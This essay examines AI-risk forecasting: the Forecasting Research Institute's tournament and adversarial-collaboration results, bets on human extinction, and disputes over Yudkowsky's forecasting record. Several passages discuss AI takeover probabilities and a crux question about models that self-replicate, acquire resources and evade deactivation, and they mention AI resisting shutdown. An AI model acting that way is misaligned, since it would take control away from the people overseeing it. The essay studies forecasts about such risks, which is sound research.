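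The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that these arguments changed few minds, even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. A reader of the announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, the forecasters most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Yudkowsky had said that he and Christiano would consult the same trend lines about the next year, and these larger groups seem to do so too.

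Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

Several participants later blamed the format. One doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

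About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. The experts were therefore not a neutral sample of their professions, and the gap between the two groups' forecasts partly reflects who chose to spend months on a tournament about human extinction.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already thought about the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a forecast such as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction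 by 2030 is probably much less precise than it looks.

Reciprocal scoring appeared to favour the less worried. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters had outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they know more about AI.

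The institute asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks to humanity. The superforecasters, like the other group, gave AI the largest share.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September, and its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes.

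| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The olympiad result favors the experts over the superforecasters by 1.9 bits. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by six bits, or about 65 to one. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the true figure is much lower. The experts also did badly, since they gave each of the four outcomes a probability below 50%.

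Christiano's losing forecast of 8% looks better beside the tournament's forecasts. It was close to the experts' figure, and if the questions had the same terms, he would have gained about 1.8 bits against the superforecasters and Yudkowsky 2.8. The tournament's participants also had several more months of evidence than either man, and could still revise their forecasts after Google announced Minerva's result on MATH. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's later study, notes that the superforecasters had expected the first gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

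Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between a median participant and one slightly above average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament.

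Experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields.

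The institute then checked whether the people with the most accurate short-term forecasts were more or less worried about the long term. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This tournament therefore provides almost no help in settling the argument about extinction by trusting the better forecasters.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to the argument. The 38 questions covered topics including AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Someone who always expects little change would score well on such questions, but the argument about AI is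 over whether that expectation will prove wrong. The four AI results are more relevant and favour the more worried group, though they measure how fast AI improves and not how dangerous it is.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight more weeks of argument

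Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given the arguments for AI risk a fair hearing. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered these arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

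The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the institute or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. Several had good forecasting records. The institute began its search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the study.

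The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

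The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs.

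The concerned group resembled the moderates of 2021 more than the pessimists. Its members' first estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 4% to 65%, and none of them thought it almost certain. The group's final median of 20% was close to Christiano's 22% for a takeover, although the study defines catastrophe more narrowly. The study therefore compared people roughly as worried as the moderates with people much less worried than either Christiano or Yudkowsky.

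The two groups still disagreed under a looser definition of catastrophe. The worried group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the unworried group gave 1%.

At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. Both sides knew that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and that the concerned group thought alignment was a hard technical problem. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. This argument reverses the sceptics' claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so a sceptic who had overlooked it would have missed an important part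 of the other side's case. Even so, the study makes Alexander's explanation look much weaker.

### How the study scored cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the best 33 into precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. It chose a few for closer study, which took about an hour each. Nearly all had a deadline in 2030.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the probabilities for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the participant's original estimate of catastrophe.

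They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. If she gives catastrophe probability p, her uncertainty in bits is −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). It is one bit when p is 50% and falls to zero as she becomes certain either way.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, so her uncertainty is 0.722 bits. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and her uncertainty will be 0.855 bits. If it doesn't, she will lower her estimate to 15.7%, and her uncertainty will be 0.627 bits. She therefore expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty to about 0.707 bits on average. This reduction of 0.015 bits, or about 2%, was a good score by the study's standards.

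The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two separate disasters by 2030, with a large and growing number of deaths. But they gave this a probability of about 0.25%, so the question had very little expected value. The researchers called such alarming but unlikely events red flags and listed them separately.

The researchers also measured value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. One question was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and escape deactivation "in the wild". On that question, a pair under the aliases Blake and Yael, who put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%, had the median score of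 all pairs.

Blake gave a 15% chance that METR would reach this conclusion and Yael gave 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. If METR did reach it, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it did not, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Weighting these gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%, which they reported as 1.2 points.

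### Which cruxes scored best

The question about METR was the best at bringing the groups together. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the top crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next best question was the top crux for seven. The 5% is therefore close to the largest reduction in disagreement that could be expected from any one of the study's questions for 2030 for a typical pair.

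The table gives the groups' median answers for this question and four others. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to average out as they would for one person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
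| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

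For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question named Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, so the group was prepared to follow people on both sides of the 2021 debates. The median sceptic wouldn't have updated at all on these researchers' views, and one explained that they "seem to think very differently to me". This question was also the most divisive in the study. The researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, and if they didn't, the concerned group would become more worried while the sceptics' views would stay the same.

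The question about METR is expected to narrow the gap mainly because the concerned participants would lower their estimates a little if years passed and no one found these abilities. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but the sceptics thought this very unlikely, so it contributed little to the expected narrowing.

A positive finding could therefore settle the question at any time, but the reassuring answer cannot come before the deadline at the end of 2030. It is unclear whether any of the study's cruxes has already been met. The wording is also ambiguous. One reader asked whether a system would count as evading deactivation if its other copies started a replacement, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters and run there, which is much harder.

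Several popular topics had no value to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. The researchers suspected that poor wording had spoiled some questions. For example, participants cared whether AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but not whether four peer-reviewed papers would claim to have shown such behavior.

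Whether AI could solve novel mathematical problems was another question whose answer would have changed few participants' minds about extinction. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of meeting the study's standard by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. Learning the answer would have removed none of the median sceptic's uncertainty and only 0.3% of the median concerned participant's.

The institute also asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group. The question would have made an excellent bet about growth, but the 22 participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make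 no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that such AI was becoming dangerous. Both groups included people of each opinion. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had managed to bet on growth, observers might have learned who was right about the economy but not whether to worry more.

### Did the study pick the wrong people?

The institute deliberately chose people whose views were far apart. Critics can object that this made the result predictable, since people with extreme views may be the hardest to persuade, and that a study of people nearer the middle might have found better cruxes.

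In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to close much of the gap, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less. Suppose a sceptic thought there was a good chance that some event by 2030 would convince her that AI was very dangerous. She would have to include that chance in her estimate of the danger today, so the estimate could not be tiny.

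Consistency limits how far a sceptic can expect her estimate to move. If it is 0.1%, she can't give more than a 10% chance to its later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already the full 0.1%. The best crux therefore scored low partly because the participants were so far apart. Its low score doesn't show that events before 2030 will be uninformative. If the sceptics are wrong about which events are likely, they could learn much more than they expect.

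Selecting participants with extreme views may partly explain why so few changed their minds, since people with moderate estimates have more room to move. But selection can't explain everything. Participants in the 2022 tournament were not chosen for extreme views on AI, and few of them changed their minds either. The researchers who did select for extreme views were also trying to explain a large disagreement, so they needed participants who disagreed strongly.

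The institute offered other explanations for the weak cruxes. A 2030 deadline leaves 70 years in which much could still happen. There may be better questions that nobody proposed, and the institute invited readers to suggest some. It also asked about only one event at a time. Several surprising events together might change people's forecasts much more, but the study has no figures for that.

### A disagreement about when

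The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the longer term. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics' low estimates of the risk of catastrophe therefore didn't depend on AI progress stopping. They thought the remaining tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that society might choose not to use such systems widely.

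The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group gave a 35% chance of this happening before 2100, compared with 7.6% for the sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

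The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics wanted to see confirmed by real demonstrations.

Readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One thought people who predict a break with history must offer a theory because they have no precedents to cite. Another accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably too weak, especially since the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3%.

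The superforecasters' record is not strong evidence that they are right on this kind of question, because it comes mainly from political and economic events within two years, and they did worse than the experts on the four AI results from the 2022 tournament. Still, the fact that they weren't persuaded is some evidence against the argument for high risk, because they spent a median of 80 hours on it and could mostly explain what the other side believed.

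## Bets on human extinction

Participants in the tournaments could say how likely AI was to wipe out humanity because none of them had to collect any money if it did. But someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they are right. If Ana bets Ben $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and she is right, neither of them will be alive to settle the bet. If she is wrong, she pays him $100, so she can only lose money, however confident she is.

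The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. Ben gives Ana $100 when they make the bet, and she repays a larger sum if the world survives. If it doesn't, she has at least had the use of the money. In *Betting on bad futures*, the repayment is the original sum plus interest and a penalty for being wrong. Several of the writer's colleagues had seen a film and were worried that the world would end later that year, but they all refused to bet.

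### The 2017 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who often bets on his opinions in public. In January 2017, Caplan announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030.

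The bet came more than four years before the MIRI debates. Yudkowsky's opponent, Caplan, is a sceptic rather than a moderate, and called Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful".

Yudkowsky wrote the detailed rules, which favour Caplan. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would owe him $200 even if an AI had seized power or killed most of humanity. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control, but not if they build one and release it without controlling it. If everyone seems to be alive, Yudkowsky can't argue that they live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. Yudkowsky's debt passes to his main heir only if that person inherits more than $200.

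Yudkowsky explained the bet's origin in the comments. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit Caplan's winning streak by giving him a bet he could win only if humanity survived. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but said people might draw conclusions from his instinct that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

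### Why the price says little about belief

Caplan called his bet with Yudkowsky primarily a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. At 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years, so if rates were that high, he could have doubled his money without the bet. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either. He thought the difference might be that two prominent people had gone on record.

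Suppose Ana accepts the same terms purely for the money. Leaving extinction aside, she values $1 today as much as (1 + r)^T dollars in T years, where r is a yearly real rate. If she gives extinction before the deadline a probability p, she expects to repay 2(1 − p) dollars for every dollar she receives. She breaks even when these amounts are equal, so

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

Over 13 years, her break-even probability of extinction is 50% if r is zero, about 35% if r is 2%, and roughly zero if r is 5.5%. At 5.5%, she would accept the bet even if she thought extinction was almost impossible. At 2%, she would accept whether she thought the probability was 36% or 99%, so an observer could not tell which she believed.

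Even these figures assume that Ana can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. If a bank lends her $100 at a real rate of 2%, she will owe about $129 after 13 years, compared with the $200 she would owe Ben. She escapes either debt if the world ends, so her expected repayment is 129(1 − p) to the bank or 200(1 − p) to Ben. The bank is cheaper unless she is certain of extinction, so even if her fear is a good reason to borrow, she has no financial reason to borrow from Ben.

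A reader who emailed Caplan about this reported that Caplan already knew, and that these were the best odds he could get. Yudkowsky had run into the same problem years earlier, when he proposed a market for people who disagreed about when an apocalypse would come. Someone who expected an early date might receive an ounce of gold a year until that date, and pay back two ounces a year afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson objected that prices in such a market would just reflect interest rates, and Yudkowsky added a note to his proposal accepting that it wouldn't work.

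### Greg Colbourn's bets

In June 2024, Vasco Grilo made a similar but larger bet. Most of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. He wanted to win money for animal welfare by betting against someone very worried about AI, and thought of Greg Colbourn. Colbourn supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI.

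*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. The payment is due in January 2028, so the bet is still open.

Colbourn had told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. In the discussion of the bet, he gave a 50% chance that he would not have to repay because of doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Because both men published these figures, the bet can provide more evidence than its price alone would. If humanity survives 2027, the result will favour Grilo's view by two to one, or one bit, as much as Yudkowsky gained from the olympiad.

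The bet was an expensive way to raise money. Doubling a debt in three years and eight months amounts to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. One commenter said that Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000 and paid back about 15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise. At a constant 10%, he would have owed about €14,200 by January 2028.

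Colbourn's main motive was to show that he took the danger seriously. He also thought the money would do PauseAI more than twice as much good in 2024 as in 2028, and he expected his own investments to more than double if the world survived. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed AI risk altogether, and had offered to bet up to $250,000. Another commenter thought it slightly harmful for people to accept bad odds for publicity and present the bet as a statement of belief. The harm was small here because Colbourn publicly explained his motives and his probability.

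In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Colbourn had accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky, with a larger stake. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan thought this a much better deal than his first bet because the deadline was less than four years away. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

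The table compares the three bets. The last three columns give the break-even probability of extinction for different values of r.

| Bet | Time to repay | Implied real interest rate | r = 0 | r = 2% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3 years 8 months | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Under 4 years | Over 18% | 50% | About 46% | About 40% |

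Someone betting only for the money would take either of the later bets only if they put the probability of extinction near one half or couldn't borrow at less than about 20% interest. Yudkowsky's terms didn't require so high an estimate. But Colbourn wasn't betting only for the money, and his published estimate of 50% is better evidence of what he believes than his acceptance of the bet.

### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

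Caplan also wrote that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. He thought pessimists would obviously do this if they took their view seriously.

This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who is almost certain that the world will end soon, but a much weaker one to people with more moderate probabilities. Suppose Ana sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years and can borrow at a real rate of 3%. For each $100 she borrows, she would owe $134 after ten years if the world survived, so she expects to repay about $108. That lowers her effective interest rate from 3% to about 0.7%, which gives her a reason to borrow more, but not to ruin herself in the 80% of cases where she lives. Pessimists also tend to want money for preventing the catastrophe, and many may not see how a personal loan would help. And as Colbourn found, a bank lends according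 to the borrower's income, whatever the borrower thinks about AI.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied similar reasoning to whole markets. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to kill them or make them rich. Real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or markets were badly wrong and philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good immediately.

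*No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* disputes this use of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. An investor who bets on rising rates profits before AI arrives only if many other people start saving less, so she is betting that ordinary consumers will notice the danger early enough for her to enjoy her winnings. If she expects them to notice too late, she has no reason to make the trade, and her belief never affects the price.

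### Will the pessimist pay?

Ben has to worry about default as well as extinction. One commenter on the 2017 bet thought its value depended mostly on whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. If Caplan had seen a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would never pay, his expected real return would have fallen from 5.5% to about 3.7% a year, even with no risk of extinction.

For his own bet, Grilo assumed that his €10,000 would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation in shares and grow to about €12,000. The bet was therefore worthwhile only if he expected to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000. He expected 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn.

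Securing the loan tends to defeat the loan's purpose. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he would have had less to spend before the predicted extinction than if he had made no bet. One commenter told him he would do better to donate his own money to PauseAI. Colbourn replied that he planned to hold about half his money for the long term anyway, since he gave humanity roughly a 50% chance of lasting more than five years. He was willing to offer a house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him such a contract probably couldn't be enforced.

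That left his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake. A commenter pointed out that someone nearly sure the world will end in a few years has little reason to protect her reputation beyond then. She might sincerely decide to spend everything on preventing the catastrophe and deal with her creditors if it never came. Colbourn rejected this, saying that people who burned the commons for short-term gain had created the danger. His answer may reassure lenders who know him, but the objection still applies to pessimists in general. The more certain they are of an early end, the less a lender can rely on their savings or their concern for their reputation.

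In 2025, another donor used a legal deed for a conditional gift to try to make the promise easier to enforce. The donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. Under this condition, unlike the terms Caplan and Grilo accepted, the pessimist wins even if a disaster leaves a few survivors.

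### Surviving until the deadline

Sumner joked that Caplan was right about 2030 because the world wouldn't end until the early 2040s. Someone who really believed that would be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and still expect Caplan to win the bet.

Suppose Ana gives a 90% chance that AI will eventually kill everyone, and a 10% chance that it will do so by 2030. If people are still alive in 2030, she should lower her 90% to about 89%. Ben, who thinks extinction is impossible, gains only about 0.15 bits over her, because she also expected people to survive that long. Survival would count heavily only against people who had given an early catastrophe a high probability, as Colbourn did.

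A bet on human survival until 2030 would also do little to separate sceptics from moderates. Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover at any date, so his probability of survival until 2030 could hardly have been below 78%. Even if it was 78%, a sceptic who was certain of survival would outscore him by only about a third of a bit.

Optimists win every settled bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to settle a bet that the pessimist had won. Observers should therefore give this record no weight and look instead at the probabilities people stated beforehand.

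Other bets let either side collect, but only because they are about something other than extinction. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if Caplan judges that the world has changed dramatically enough, for good or ill, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky could collect after an economic boom, which would not show that AI was dangerous.

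An older bet comes closer to the central claim about alignment. According to LessWrong's *Bets registry*, a user called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI "without paying any attention to Friendliness" (roughly what people now call alignment) and the world doesn't end. The bet has no deadline, so he doesn't lose if AI just takes longer than he expected. The odds are also much steeper than in the 2017 bet. Ignoring interest, he would expect a profit only if he gave less than a 1% chance to somebody building such an AI and humanity surviving it. But with only $10 paid, the bet may have been a joke or a gesture, and the wording may let him avoid paying. The leading AI companies all do some work on alignment, so if one of them built a superintelligence and everyone survived, Yudkowsky could argue that the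 company had paid attention to Friendliness.

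## Disputes over predictions that were never written as bets

Pessimists and moderates never bet on most of their predictions about the future of AI, but both sides have gone back through old essays, talks and tweets to work out who was right. In the olympiad bet, each man had stated a probability, and Christiano published detailed rules before the last contest. In these other disputes, people had to decide what someone had predicted, how confident he had been and whether it had come true, and they usually already had a strong opinion of him.

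### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

By the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky was writing publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and two posts questioned how far readers should trust him. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong user called Jotto compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto argued that to have a forecasting record, a forecaster must publish forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, give probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

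Yudkowsky had complained that Metaculus forecasters were revising their estimates for a weak form of AGI in a predictable direction, and implied that he had reached the same view six years earlier. But he had not published forecasts to compare with theirs. He had also claimed, while arguing with Christiano, that he had done better than Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how suddenly AI would advance. Jotto saw both claims as opinions formed after the event.

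Yudkowsky declined to name a year for AGI because he thought that doing so harmed his thinking, that his stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions, and that talking about timelines was bad for people's mental health. He conceded, however, that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. Jotto replied that practice would improve the probabilities, and that a person who forecasts badly over three years hardly deserves more trust over thirty. But Jotto praised Yudkowsky for betting with Caplan, and later added a note about the olympiad bet.

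The four conditions are sensible, but very few people in AI safety meet them, as a later reviewer of the post pointed out. The reviewer also thought Jotto had focused too much on Yudkowsky. If a forecaster doesn't meet the conditions, there is one less reason to trust him, but that doesn't show that he forecasts badly. Jotto also applied the conditions inconsistently. A few weeks later, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published a list of Yudkowsky's supposed mistakes. Jotto promoted it, although it was no more quantitative than the claims he had dismissed. When someone complained about this, Jotto replied that otherwise nobody could question a pundit whose forecasts they couldn't formally score.

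Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. The table lists Garfinkel's six examples and the answers one of Yudkowsky's defenders gave.

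| Period | What Garfinkel counted against Yudkowsky | The defender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | He expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default | He was about 20, and has disowned what he wrote before 2002 |
| 2001 | He expected his own small institute to build an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | He called this "only a guess" that depended on funding |
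| 2008 | He expected a few programmers with little computing power to write an AI that would improve itself and suddenly take over | Progress may still turn out to be sudden |
| Early 2010s | He put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments with important gaps | The arguments were good enough, and 50% was probably too low |
| 2016 | He relied on theorems about consistent preferences to show that AI would be dangerous | The argument is sound, and critics had misunderstood it |
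| 2022 | He had not publicly taken these mistakes into account | He had admitted the early mistakes and still believes the rest |

Only the first two forecasts had clearly failed. Yudkowsky gave no probability for either, and Garfinkel did not compare them with anyone else's forecasts from the time, so no one can calculate a likelihood ratio. The next three examples depend on whether Garfinkel was right about AI, which he and Yudkowsky's defenders already disagreed about.

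The 2008 debate shows how hard it is to score an old argument. Hanson had stressed computing power and data, and Garfinkel thought AI had since developed more as Hanson expected. But Garfinkel noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. The defender first wrote that Christiano had judged Hanson's predictions particularly bad, then corrected this. Christiano thought Hanson had been more accurate about how sudden and competitive progress would be.

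Even quotations need to be read carefully. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had called it at least plausible that the economy could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. According to Garfinkel's footnote, Hanson had suggested this figure, and Yudkowsky said it didn't sound right except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Before that, Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude. Garfinkel thought this was still extreme, and I agree, but it differs from the forecast of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week.

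### The charge of selective choice

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in the post and said a full survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. In a later comment, he explained that some years earlier he had read many old papers and mailing-list discussions and come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind first, realised he couldn't show that they were typical, and added warnings instead of doing a proper count.

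The defender said he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. If that is true, the list is almost worthless as evidence, because a critic would be about equally likely to find six embarrassing examples whether or not Yudkowsky was unusually overconfident.

Garfinkel's best reply was about the nanotechnology forecast, which the defender had compared to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He added that the belief closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. This seems right to me, and it makes the nanotechnology forecast, the oldest example on the list, more informative than the three from 2008 to 2016. It is still a single forecast by someone that young. Garfinkel also conceded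 that his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky needed more support than his post gave, and said he might drop the example about consistent preferences.

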